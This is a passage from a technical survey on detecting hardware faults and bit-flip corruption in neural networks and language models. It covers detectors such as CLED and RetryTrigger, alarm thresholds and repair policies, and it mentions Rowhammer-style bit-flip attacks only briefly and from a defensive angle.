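To collect examples, the team made 52 kinds of change to working models. One change replaced the attention mask, which controls which tokens a model can use, with zeros. The team trained each changed model five times, alongside unchanged copies with the same random seeds, and kept the change only if it made the results consistently worse. In encoder models such as BERT, 81.7% of the changes passed this test, compared with 55.1% in decoder models, which generate text. DEFault++ therefore never trained on the mildest faults, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether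 it can find them.

The check signals are about 1,600 measurements per training run, grouped by component. A small neural network processes each group, then combines information from groups whose components are connected in a transformer's data flow. DEFault++ names the cause by comparing the result with the average training example for each possible cause and picking the closest.

| F1 score | Encoder models | Decoder models |
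|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| Naming the component | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Naming the cause | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| Detecting a fault, best earlier tool | 0.566 | 0.702 |

The benchmark has equal numbers of faulty and correct runs, so the published precision and recall imply false alarm rates of about 21% for encoders and 9% for decoders. These rates may be acceptable for a developer who already suspects a mistake, but they would be too high for checking every answer from a deployed model.

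Knowing how the components are connected helped most with naming the faulty one. Without this information, the F1 score for encoders fell from 0.850 to 0.742 for naming the component, but only from 0.826 to 0.782 for detection.

Jahan and colleagues also reproduced 11 real mistakes from public software projects. DEFault++ detected eight and named the right component in all eight, but found the right cause in only four. One of the three it missed had crashed before producing anything to measure. In one success, a program had merged three weight matrices into one, but fine-tuning kept updating the three originals, which the model no longer used. Training finished without an error, but the model failed to learn. DEFault++ had trained on a different mistake with a similar effect, in which the matrices stayed in use but received no updates.

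Even a partly wrong diagnosis can be useful. In a study with 21 developers, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1% to 83.3% when they could see the diagnosis, although it named the wrong cause in three of the four cases.

### Using a detector on a different kind of fault

A detector can detect a new kind of fault, whatever its physical cause, if the fault disturbs the check signals in a similar way to faults the detector was trained on. The merged-matrix and frozen-update mistakes are an example.

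In the most direct test on hardware faults, Rahaman and colleagues trained their detector on bit flips chosen to do as much damage as possible. It was 95.5% accurate on new flips of this kind and 93.8% accurate on random flips. Both kinds change stored weights, so this is a fairly easy test. The paper doesn't report results for training on random flips and testing on chosen ones.

Results can be much worse when the pattern of damage in testing differs from the one in training. *Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors* (2025) trained small neural networks to correct the outputs of a defective circuit that imitates a neural network. The defects formed patterns such as a circle, the area outside a circle, or a checkerboard. Correctors trained on a circle and tested on the area outside it, or the other way round, usually recovered less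 than 10 percentage points of accuracy and sometimes made the results worse. Those trained on a checkerboard recovered less than 5 points on any other pattern. A detector might do better, because correcting an output is harder than flagging it as wrong.

It remains unclear whether a CCED detector trained on weight flips would catch stuck-at faults. Gao and colleagues warned that success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other, and trained new detectors instead of testing old ones. A builder who doesn't know which faults to expect should therefore train on several kinds and keep at least one other kind only for testing.

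*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) sets out a test plan that separates several forms of this problem by keeping some fault strengths, hardware locations and combinations of faults out of training, then measuring performance on each held-out group. For FlightLLM, this would mean training on faults in some vector units and testing on the others. That should be a fairly easy test, because vector units within a matrix unit behave alike. Leaving out a whole matrix unit or a bit position would be harder.

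### Deliberate bit-flip attacks

An attacker can flip bits with Rowhammer, for example, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing the rows next to them. Liu, Yin and colleagues write in *NeuroPots* that some attackers want to reduce the whole model to random guessing, while others want it to misclassify only certain inputs.

Bit flips chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random ones. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack that lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 with integer weights from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. In the TERMon tests, 500 random flips in the integer weights of a much smaller network had almost no effect.

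Severe damage can make an attack easier to notice. On ResNet-50, Rahaman and colleagues' detector was 95% accurate for the most destructive attack, which lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 22%. It was 89% accurate for random flips, which lowered the model's accuracy to 47%. The detector was less accurate for attacks on some language models, at 74% for BERT-Large and 82% for Llama-3.2-1B.

These figures apply only to the attacks that the team tried. A detection rate for random flips is an average over possible faults, weighted by how likely each is to happen by chance. Suppose 1% of the flips in a model with 93 million bits are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of those. It still misses about 9,300 harmful flips. A random fault will rarely be one of them, but an attacker doesn't choose at random, so the 99% rate doesn't predict how likely the detector is to catch an attack.

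Attacks on particular inputs can also be hard to detect. *ObfusBFA* (2025) explains that such an attack keeps the model's predictions correct for all other inputs. The flipped weights persist, but most outputs may show no sign of them, so the detector doesn't get the repeated chances that make other persistent faults easy to catch.

Checking the stored weights avoids both problems, because it doesn't rely on the outputs looking unusual. *RADAR* (2021) divides each layer's weights into groups and computes a two-bit checksum for each. While the model is in use, the system recomputes the checksums and compares them with securely stored copies. Sateesan and Dushku did not test TERMon on chosen bit flips, and they recommend using it to supplement such checks.

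## Detecting faults in models that generate text

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, so a detector has to check it only once. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and a fault at any step can change every later token.

### Why text is harder to monitor

A language model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in its key-value cache. It then scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the scoring until the answer is complete. Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, far too many for a small detector to take every score as input at every step.

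Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. If a detector flags a share *f* of uncorrupted tokens, independently each time, the share of *n*-token answers with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the false-alarm rate per token, *f*, is 0.1%, about 39% of 500-token answers would set off at least one false alarm. Keeping that share to 1% requires lowering *f* to about 0.002%.

An even spread of softmax values is also less suspicious in text generation than in image classification. It is a warning sign after "The capital of France is", where one token should dominate, but normal at the start of a new sentence, where dozens may be reasonable.

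A wrong token becomes part of the input to every later step. The model may continue from it with ordinary scores, so the clearest evidence of a brief fault may last only one step. Huang and colleagues injected single bit flips at different stages in three language models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Without faults, the models solved an average of 42.4% of the programming problems in HumanEval. An arithmetic fault in the step that produces the first token lowered this to 38.5%, while one at a random later step lowered it only to 42.0%. Some of the later faults may have struck after the model had finished its answer, so the second figure probably understates their danger. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results, which repeats only one step.

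Customers of a commercial service often see little more than the generated text. Zhu, Conde and colleagues (2024) noted in *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models* that OpenAI gave its users probabilities for only the top five tokens at each step. Although the company that runs the model can read the scores for every token, an outside customer needs a detector that works on the text alone.

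### What a flipped exponent bit does to a summary

To test whether faults visibly change the text a model generates, Zhu and colleagues flipped bits in the 32-bit weights of T5, a 247-million-parameter model that they used to summarize news articles. They measured quality with Rouge-1, the share of words in a human-written summary that also appear in the model's. T5 scored 0.408 without faults. The table shows the effect of flipping a bit from 0 to 1, which makes the weight larger.

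| Exponent bit | Weight multiplied by | Rouge-1 | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.088 | The same text for every article |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.060 | Random strings |
| 3 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 0.028 | Random strings |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.104 | Random strings or grammar errors |
| 5 | 256 | 0.309 | Grammar errors |

The identical texts come from an overflow. T5 regularly normalizes its hidden values by dividing them by a measure of their overall size, which it computes from their squares. A flip in the top exponent bit can make a value so large that its square overflows to infinity, and dividing by infinity gives zero. The layer then passes on zeros regardless of the article. One such fault produced a string of headlines that included "What's New in New York City?", much as the chip in the proton beam kept outputting "bird". If the fault persisted, an operator could catch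 it by noticing that different inputs gave the same output.

Flips in the next three bits don't overflow, but they can change the token scores so much that T5 outputs gibberish. A flip in the fifth bit changes the scores only slightly, and T5 repeats or leaves out words. In one summary, the Palestinian Authority "signed the International Criminal on Wednesday".

Only flips in the top bit do much harm on average, because that bit is almost always 0 in T5's weights, as it was in the Stable Diffusion study. The next four bits are 0 in only about 1% of cases, so a random flip there usually turns a 1 into a 0, which shrinks the weight and has little effect. Flips also had a negligible effect in the weights that decide which words attend to which, because the softmax in that calculation limits the damage.

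OPUS-MT, a translation model with 78 million parameters, was vulnerable only in the top exponent bit. Flips there reduced its translation score from 0.219 to zero. Some translations repeated one word over and over, and others were empty.

### Sixteen features of the output text

CLED exploits the fact that so many of these outputs are obviously not English. For each finished text, it computes sixteen numbers:

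- the shares of words with a capital letter in the middle, with four or more consonants in a row, and with three or more identical characters in a row
- the frequencies of punctuation marks, digits, spaces and vowels, and the inverse of the average word length
- the frequencies of nouns, verbs, adverbs, pronouns, determiners (such as "the"), adpositions (such as "in"), numerals and particles (such as "to" in "to go").

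None of these numbers can show on its own that a text is corrupted. The ordinary word "length", for example, has four consonants in a row. A random forest of 50 trees, each applying at most ten tests in sequence, learns which combinations of the numbers are normal.

For T5, Zhu and colleagues flipped random bits until they had 100 faults that each changed at least one of 11,490 summaries. They then built a dataset of 11,490 clean and 11,490 corrupted summaries, and trained the forest on 80% of it. They followed the same procedure for OPUS-MT, with about 8,500 clean and 8,500 corrupted Chinese-to-English translations.

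| Main model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Main model's running time | CLED's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 89% | 2% | 453 ms | 11 ms |
| OPUS-MT | 91% | 1% | 113 ms | 11 ms |

Zhu and colleagues also report recall of 93% and 95%, which doesn't match these detection rates. Each recall figure is probably the average of two shares: the corrupted texts that the forest classified correctly and the clean texts that it classified correctly.

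CLED catches close to 90% of corrupted texts with a false alarm rate of 1%, but catching 95% raises that rate to about 20%. This is most likely because the remaining corrupted texts have much the same features as normal ones.

The results may overstate how well the method detects new faults, because Zhu and colleagues appear to have put summaries from the same faults in both the training and the test data. When a fault produces the same text for every article, that text would then appear in both.

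CLED takes about a thousand times as long as the random forest for BERT, probably because it has to identify nouns, verbs and other kinds of word. But it runs once per answer, not once per token, and its running time doesn't depend on the size of the main model. CLED needs enough text to compute reliable frequencies, so if a service displays each word as the model produces it, the user will have read much of a corrupted answer before CLED can flag it.

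### Why fluent errors escape

The sixteen features don't measure meaning. Zhu and colleagues point out that a grammar-based check accepts both "I play basketball" and "I play melon", since each has a pronoun, a verb and a noun. The features also depend little on word order, so swapping the names in "Smith sued Jones" would leave them unchanged.

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found faults of this kind in models that solve school mathematics problems. In one example, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a solution. The model continued fluently and reached the wrong answer. A wrong number or name in a summary would be just as hard for CLED to detect.

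It is less clear how often faults cause subtly wrong answers. Sun and colleagues divided the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B into garbled and subtly wrong text. Subtly wrong answers were the majority in every case except Qwen with faults in its weights. However, the researchers counted any answer that differed from the correct solution, including those the model would have got wrong on working hardware, so their results overstate how common subtle corruption is.

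Garbled text may account for nearly all the damage that faulty weights do to Qwen. Two flipped bits in a weight lowered Qwen's accuracy by 13.1% relative to its fault-free level, and 13.3% of its outputs were garbled. Faults in its arithmetic garbled only about 1% of outputs. Falcon lost 9.4% of its accuracy to faulty weights but produced fewer garbled outputs than Qwen, so more of its errors were probably fluent. A detector like CLED could therefore work well for one combination of model and fault type but miss much of the damage in another.

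Detection also depends on the language of the output. Huang and colleagues noticed that faults sometimes made a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, which features based on English spelling would probably flag. A service that answers in many languages would need features suited to each one, and a check that the answer is in the language the user expects. Zhu and colleagues tested only English output. Checking program code would also require a forest trained on code, because its punctuation and word forms are unusual.

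### Reading the token scores with RetryTrigger

A detector with access to the token scores might catch some fluent errors, because a wrong word can look normal on the page while its scores do not. Jiao and Yu (2026), in *RetryTrigger*, reduced the scores at each step to ten numbers and added the running time as an eleventh:

- the three highest probabilities, the gap between the top two, and the total probability of the top ten tokens
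- the entropy of the probabilities
- the mean, spread, asymmetry and peakedness of the logits.

The classifier is LightGBM, a fast version of gradient-boosted trees. It takes eleven inputs, so it stays small even when the vocabulary has 152,000 tokens. If it flags any token, or the average of the signals over the whole answer, the system discards the answer and runs the main model once more.

To collect examples, Jiao and Yu flipped one or two bits in a single 16-bit activation and compared the output with the fault-free one. They checked differing outputs by hand and accepted harmless rewordings as correct. They trained a separate detector for each of seven main models, then tested the whole system on ten new inputs per model. The table shows the results for single flips.

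| Main model | Task | Corrupted outputs, unprotected | Corrupted outputs, protected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Judging sentiment | 1.60% | 0.09% | 97.7% |
| BioMedBERT | Filling in a missing word | 2.36% | 0.28% | 90.6% |
| T5-Small | Translation | 3.00% | 0.14% | 98.9% |
| MiniMind | Answering questions | 3.60% | 0.18% | 99.0% |
| Opt | Completing text | 4.50% | 0.26% | 98.9% |
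| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | Completing code | 5.65% | 0.41% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Completing code | 7.00% | 0.63% | 98.5% |

RoBERTa and BioMedBERT make only one prediction per input, so five of the seven models generate text.

On average, the detectors caught 97% of corrupted outputs, but the system removed only 93%. Jiao and Yu attribute much of the remaining corruption to reruns that also failed. Their figures are consistent with a test that also injected a random fault into every rerun. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 7.0% of runs fail and the detector misses 1.5% of those, which leaves 0.11% of outputs corrupted. If 7.0% of the reruns also fail, they add 0.48%. The total of 0.59% is close to the measured 0.63%. In ordinary use, a second soft error during the rerun would be extremely unlikely, so the system should remove nearly all the errors that the detector catches.

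#### How much the classifier contributes

Most of the faults were easy to detect without a classifier because, as Jiao and Yu explain, a large majority made some of the signals infinite or NaN. A rough calculation for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B supports this. A random flip in a 16-bit number hits the top exponent bit 6.25% of the time, and two flips hit it 12.5% of the time. The shares of corrupted outputs were 7.0% and 12.6% respectively, so flips in that one bit could account for nearly all the corruption.

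The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence that RetryTrigger catches subtle faults. Jiao and Yu don't compare it with a simple filter for NaN and infinite values, or give a separate detection rate for faults that leave every signal finite. That rate would show whether the token scores help detect the fluent errors that CLED misses.

The choice of classifier affected how many alarms were false. Logistic regression caught 91.8% of corrupted cases on average, but only 55% of its alarms were genuine, compared with 96% for LightGBM. XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, was almost as good as LightGBM.

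The most useful signals varied by model. For RoBERTa and MiniMind, the best detectors left out the highest probability and the gap between the top two, and relied more on the overall shape of the logits. Including running time improved detection for T5-Small but worsened it for RoBERTa and Qwen2.5-Coder. Jiao and Yu included it because a hardware fault might cause a brief delay, but a bit flipped by software can't cause one. In these tests, an unusual running time may simply mean that the fault made the answer longer or shorter.

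### The cost of checking every token

Jiao and Yu report an average overhead of 4.1% for RetryTrigger, measured as the share of runs that the system repeated when every run contained a fault. Most of these reruns were justified, and false alarms accounted for only 0.24 percentage points. In normal use, where faults are rare, reruns would add almost no overhead.

The checks themselves add much more running time. Jiao and Yu timed two versions, one that checks each token as it appears and one that waits for the whole answer. The table shows the total added running time, calculated from their measurements, including 2 to 7 percentage points for reruns.

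| Main model | Checking each token | Checking the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMind | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38% | 161% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 45% | 159% |
| T5-Small | 103% | 39% |
| Opt | 180% | 458% |
| RoBERTa | – | 132% |
| BioMedBERT | – | 157% |

For Opt, RoBERTa and BioMedBERT, running the main model twice and comparing the answers would have been faster than using the classifier, even though a second run adds about 100% to the running time. Much of the classifier's delay probably comes from the software rather than the method, because computing eleven numbers from a few class scores takes almost no arithmetic, yet one check added about 9 milliseconds to RoBERTa's 7. Building the features into the main model's own scoring step should reduce the delay, but Jiao and Yu did not test this.

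Checking each token lets the system stop as soon as something looks wrong. Checking the whole answer was slower for models with large vocabularies, because the software had to process all the stored scores in one batch. It was faster for T5-Small, which generates each token in less time than a separate check takes.

Jiao and Yu counted each token as a separate example, so the false alarm rate per answer is higher than the very low rates they report. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 0.02% per token, which means about 10% of 500-token answers would contain at least one false alarm. The detector for Opt raised none in about 5,000 validation tokens, but that is too few to rule out a rate of 0.05%, which would affect 22% of 500-token answers. The answers in the training data were much shorter than 500 tokens, averaging about 12 for T5-Small and 44 for MiniMind.

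### Watching activations during decoding

Hidden activations could reveal a fault that barely changes the token scores. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that run language models, discusses the activation monitor Dr. DNA alongside RetryTrigger. The tests of Dr. DNA used vision models, so how well it would work during text generation is unknown.

Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that the classifier would catch flipped weights more easily than brief arithmetic errors. In their example, the error from a flipped weight spread to all the values in the next layer, while an error in a single activation stayed within one token's values until a normalization step removed it. A flipped weight also stays in use from one token to the next, so the classifier would have many chances to detect it, whereas a brief arithmetic error might be visible in only a few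 layers at a single step.

Normal activations vary between tokens, so it is hard to decide which values are unusual. Jiao and Yu describe an earlier method that records the range of activations in selected layers while the model produces its first token, then uses that range as a limit for the rest of the answer. This adapts the limits to each prompt and requires no fault-free recordings in advance. But a fault during the first token could widen the limits, and Huang and colleagues found that faults at this stage are among the most harmful.

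### Larger and newer models

The largest main model in these detector tests has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Sun and colleagues injected faults into Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found no clear link between model size and loss of accuracy. This suggests that larger models are not much more fragile, but the study didn't include a detector, so it doesn't show whether faults are as easy to detect in larger models.

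Quantization, which stores weights as small integers, makes harmful faults rarer. Sun and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the 16-bit original. When two bits in a weight were flipped, both quantized versions kept nearly all of their fault-free accuracy. The remaining harmful faults could be harder to detect, because they don't produce the enormous values that account for most of RetryTrigger's successes. Jiao and Yu warn that extreme quantization might reduce RetryTrigger's accuracy. They tested only 16-bit activations, and Zhu and colleagues tested only 32-bit weights.

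In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. These models can have a different kind of fault, in which the router chooses the wrong experts. Sun and colleagues flipped bits in the routers of a model that uses two of eight experts at a time. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and in 47.4% of those at least one output token changed too. Translation quality fell by only about 2%. The wrongly chosen experts are undamaged, so the fault may produce neither extreme values nor garbled text. The router's scores might be a useful extra signal, but neither CLED nor RetryTrigger has been tested on a mixture-of-experts model.

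Long reasoning outputs are the hardest case for a detector that checks every token. Sun and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps makes a model more resistant to faults, because it can recover from a corrupted token later in its reasoning. Some alarms would therefore trigger reruns of answers that would have been correct anyway. False alarms also become more likely as outputs get longer. At RetryTrigger's false-alarm rate of 0.02% per token, about 86% of 10,000-token answers would have at least one.

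Checking only the average over the whole answer avoids this accumulation but makes brief faults harder to detect. RetryTrigger's averages worked because a single NaN makes the whole average NaN. If a fault causes an unusual but finite value at one of 10,000 steps, the average changes by only a ten-thousandth as much as that value. Averaging over blocks of perhaps 50 tokens would dilute the signal less and require 200 decisions instead of 10,000.

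## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

A detector gives each output a score, and the operator has to decide which scores count as alarms and how the system responds to an alarm. Choosing the response first helps, because it determines how disruptive a false alarm is. Repeating a run takes a fraction of a second, while an emergency stop can be far more disruptive.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

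Reviriego and colleagues set the threshold from a fixed budget of repeated runs. This avoids having to estimate how harmful a wrong answer is, but it can waste most of the budget.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that repeating a run costs *R*, and that a corrupted answer costs *L* if the system lets it through. An alarm costs *R* whether or not the output is corrupted. Staying silent costs *L* if it is corrupted and nothing otherwise. If *P* is the probability of corruption, an alarm is worthwhile when *P·L* is greater than *R*, or

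P > R / L.

If a wrong answer does as much harm as 10,000 wasted runs, the system should repeat any run with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of being corrupted. Almost all of those runs will be sound. Elkan compares this to a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

A detector trained on balanced data gives scores that overstate *P*. Elkan also gives a correction for this. If faults corrupt a small fraction *b* of outputs in use, and *L* is much larger than *R*, an alarm is worthwhile when the score *s* satisfies

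s / (1 − s) > R / (b·L).

For one corrupted output per million, this gives the following thresholds:

| Cost of a wrong answer, in runs | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

At this fault rate, the usual threshold of 0.5 is right only if a wrong answer costs as much as a million runs.

The formula needs scores that are accurate probabilities, but a random forest's scores are only shares of votes, so a forest of 100 trees can't give a score of 0.999. The builder can avoid this problem by using measured rates of caught faults and false alarms. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if catching the extra faults prevents more harm than the extra false alarms cause.

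For CLIP with the ViT encoder on CIFAR-10, raising the permitted false alarm rate from 5% to 10% increased detection from 99.4% to 99.6%. If one run in a million has a harmful fault, that is about 25 million extra reruns for each extra fault caught. For the RN50 encoder on mini-ImageNet, the same change increased detection from 59.7% to 67.8%, or about 620,000 extra reruns per extra fault caught. The permitted false alarm rate should therefore often be lower for a good detector than for a poor one.

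scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for the cheapest threshold once the builder supplies the costs. The builder also has to weight the examples to match the real fault rate. Otherwise, the tool will choose a threshold for a world in which half of all outputs are corrupted.

Summary scores have the same weakness. Cano-Páez and colleagues argue that a missed fault is usually worse than a false alarm, since a missed fault could crash a drone, while a false alarm only means reloading the weights and repeating a run. They therefore report the F2 score, which treats recall as twice as important as precision. It is above 90% for all five of their main models. But precision depends on how common faults are. With one corrupted output per million, the F2 score for EfficientNetV2-S would fall from 95.8% to about 0.02%, even though the detector would be the same.

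### When almost every alarm is false

In a hypothetical system, one inference in a million suffers a harmful fault, and a detector catches 98% of these faults with a false alarm rate of 5%. Over a million inferences, the detector raises on average about 50,000 false alarms and 0.98 genuine ones. Only about one alarm in 51,000 is real, but the system repeats 5% of its inferences in response to alarms.

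A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a perfect one would leave one genuine alarm in 50,000. The false alarm rate matters far more:

| False alarm rate | Genuine alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,020 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 103 |
| 0.0001% | about 1 in 2 |

An alarm is as likely to be true as false only if the false alarm rate is about as low as the fault rate, here one in a million. The lowest false alarm rate that Reviriego and colleagues measured was 2.0%. Gao and colleagues' detector for BERT on FlightLLM reached 0.05%, which is 500 times too high.

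In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson describes the same problem in software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The example is an office that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if the software catches all 20, it must raise false alarms on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Citing studies of industrial control rooms, Axelsson expects most people to stop trusting a device when half of its alarms are false.

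People start to ignore alarms that are usually false, but a program can rerun the input every time, so CCED can tolerate a false alarm rate that would make the alarms useless to a person. Whether to act on them depends on whether catching a fault justifies the reruns. In the example, catching each fault takes about 51,000 reruns, which is nearly an hour and a half of computing for CLIP with ViT at about 0.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture. That is worthwhile if the wrong answer could crash a vehicle, but not if it would only mislabel a holiday photo. Running every input twice would take about 28 hours of extra computing per fault.

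On ordinary data-center hardware, faults are probably much rarer than one per million inferences. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's count of six training interruptions caused by silent data corruption in 54 days. Meta was training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, so the rate was about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. If machines serving users had incidents at the same rate, repeating 5% of runs would take about 170,000 GPU-hours per incident, or 20 years on a single GPU.

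That comparison is rough, because Meta's count covers only faults that interrupted the training, and one defective GPU can corrupt many answers before anyone replaces it. Still, the comparison suggests that a 5% false alarm rate is hard to justify in an ordinary data center unless wrong answers have extremely serious consequences. That rate is easier to justify where radiation makes faults common.

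### Transient faults: repeat the run once

Reviriego and colleagues handle transient faults by running the same input again after an alarm and accepting the second result, even if the detector raises another alarm. This works because their system reloads the weights for every run, so a transient fault is gone by the second run.

A second alarm on the same input gives almost no information about transient faults. On sound hardware, the same input normally produces the same softmax values and therefore the same detector score. A hard picture that triggered a false alarm will trigger it again, unless its score is so close to the threshold that small rounding differences push it to the other side. A system that repeats the run until the alarm stops could get stuck on a hard picture forever.

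| Cause of the first alarm | What the second run produces | Answer the system accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault | New scores, usually no alarm | The fault-free answer |
| Hard input, no fault | The same scores and another alarm | The same answer as before |
| Persistent fault | Often the same corrupted scores and another alarm | Still corrupted |

The system can't distinguish the second case from the third, so the rule can accept a corrupted answer after two correct alarms. Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend reloading the weights before the second run, which removes a flipped bit that stayed in working memory. Reloading doesn't help if an arithmetic unit is defective, but repeating the run on a different chip works for both faults.

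Comparing the two runs reveals much more than the alarm does. If the check signals are identical, the alarm was probably false or caused by a persistent fault. If they differ, something went wrong in one of the runs. In the one-in-a-million example, this comparison could pick out the single genuine alarm from about 50,000 false ones. The system must give identical results on fault-free hardware for this to work, which is achievable. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) confirmed in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* that their medical language model produced the same tokens after every restart.

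Their measurements also support repeating a computation instead of repairing its result. Their system can locate and correct the wrong entries in a matrix product, but recomputing the product was faster in every configuration they tried. Recomputing was 1.3 to 14 times as fast for square matrices, and 17 to 23 times as fast for the long, thin ones that a language model uses to score its vocabulary. Finding the errors took nearly all the repair time.

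A rerun also doubles the response time for the inputs that trigger it. A system with a strict deadline has to leave time for two runs on every input, even if it reruns only 5% of them. In such a system, CCED uses less energy than running every input twice, but it doesn't allow a tighter deadline.

### Persistent faults: wait for several alarms in a row

Repairing hardware or reloading a chip's configuration interrupts the service, so doing it after every false alarm can cause too much downtime. Gao and colleagues propose waiting for *N* alarms in a row, because a persistent fault keeps triggering alarms on new inputs, while false alarms on unrelated inputs seldom occur consecutively. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also analyzes waiting policies, because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

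The average time between unnecessary repairs follows from a short argument. Let *p* be the false alarm rate and *E*_N the average number of fault-free runs until *N* alarms occur in a row. The system first needs *N* − 1 alarms in a row, which takes *E*_(N−1) runs on average. The next run completes the series with probability *p*. Otherwise, the count returns to zero and the wait starts again. Therefore

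E_N = E_(N−1) + 1 + (1 − p)·E_N,

which simplifies to

E_N = (E_(N−1) + 1) / p.

ThatsMaths' *Twenty Heads in Succession* (2016) uses the same kind of argument for coin tosses. Starting from E_0 = 0 and applying the step *N* times gives

E_N = (p^−N − 1) / (1 − p).

With *p* = 5%, the average wait is 1 / 0.05 = 20 runs for one false alarm and (20 + 1) / 0.05 = 420 runs for two in a row.

The same formula gives the detection delay. Once a persistent fault is present, each run raises an alarm with probability *D*, the detection rate, so the average number of runs until the repair is

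(D^−N − 1) / (1 − D).

If the detector misses 3% of corrupted outputs, *D* is 97%, and two alarms in a row take 2.09 runs on average.

Gao and colleagues' detector for CLIP on the FlightLLM accelerator had a false alarm rate of 11.5% and missed 1.2% of faults. The formulas give the following results:

| Alarms in a row needed | Runs between unnecessary repairs | Runs to detect a real fault |
|---|---|---|
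| 1 | 8.7 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 84 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 742 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 6,459 | 4.12 |

Requiring one more alarm before a repair cuts unnecessary repairs by a factor of almost nine and delays a real repair by about one run. At 37 milliseconds per reload, unnecessary reloads would add an average of 4.3 milliseconds per picture with *N* = 1 and 0.05 milliseconds with *N* = 3. For comparison, CLIP took about 16 milliseconds per picture on the GPU used for timing.

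If the system waits, it may send out about three corrupted answers before the repair. It can limit the damage by keeping recent inputs and running them again afterward.

Waiting for several alarms in a row works badly when the detector often misses the fault. If it flags only 20% of a damaged model's outputs, getting three alarms in a row takes 155 runs on average.

### When false alarms arrive together

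The formulas assume that each alarm is independent of the one before. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and it probably fails in many real systems. False alarms tend to come from hard inputs, and hard inputs often arrive together. For example, consecutive frames from a video camera are nearly identical, so if one frame triggers a false alarm, the next two probably will too. At 30 frames per second, those three alarms would take only a tenth of a second.

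Even moderate clustering of false alarms can cut the average wait for three in a row from 742 runs to about 68. This would happen if the overall false alarm rate were still 11.5% but an input that follows a false alarm had a 50% chance of triggering another. Misses can cluster too, and a series of pictures from the classes whose scores a FlightLLM fault barely changes could keep resetting the count of consecutive alarms.

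An operator can check whether false alarms cluster by running the fault-free system on inputs in the order they arrive. If the alarms are independent, the share of alarms that immediately follow another alarm should equal the overall alarm rate. Shuffling the test data, as builders often do, would hide any clustering.

One remedy is to count only alarms from unrelated inputs, such as pictures from different cameras. Another is to confirm the fault before repairing anything, for example by comparing results with the stored values that FlightLLM uses to find a faulty unit. Gao and colleagues estimate that this comparison takes 0.6% of BERT's running time and 0.2% of CLIP's. If the values match for all three matrix units, the system can skip the repair. Because the check is so fast, the system may not need to wait for a second alarm, although the check covers only faults in the matrix units.

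### Letting old alarms fade

Some defects cause errors only occasionally, so they may never trigger several alarms in a row. In *Effective Fault Treatment for Improving the Dependability of COTS- and Legacy-based Applications*, Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues track alarms with a running score called the α-count. Each alarm adds 1 to the score, and each run without an alarm multiplies it by a constant *K* between 0 and 1, so earlier alarms count for less over time. The system acts when the score reaches a threshold.

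Suppose *K* is 0.8 and the threshold is 2.5. Two alarms raise the score to 2, a quiet run lowers it to 1.6, and another alarm raises it to 2.6, which triggers a repair. Under the rule of three in a row, the quiet run would have reset the count to zero. If alarms are independent and occur at rate *a*, the score settles around an average of

a / ((1 − a)(1 − K)).

With *K* = 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 11.5%, the average is 0.65. A persistent fault that triggers alarms on two-thirds of outputs would push the average toward 10, so it is easy to tell apart from ordinary false alarms. A larger *K* helps catch rarer errors but also lets more false alarms accumulate. Clustered false alarms are still a problem.

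Bondavalli and colleagues keep several of these scores for each component and try the least disruptive repair first. For a neural network, the system could start by repeating the run, then reload the weights, and finally take the chip out of service. Napolean and colleagues likewise recommend basing the decision to remove a chip on repeated events, and suggest comparing each device's fault rate with that of the whole fleet.

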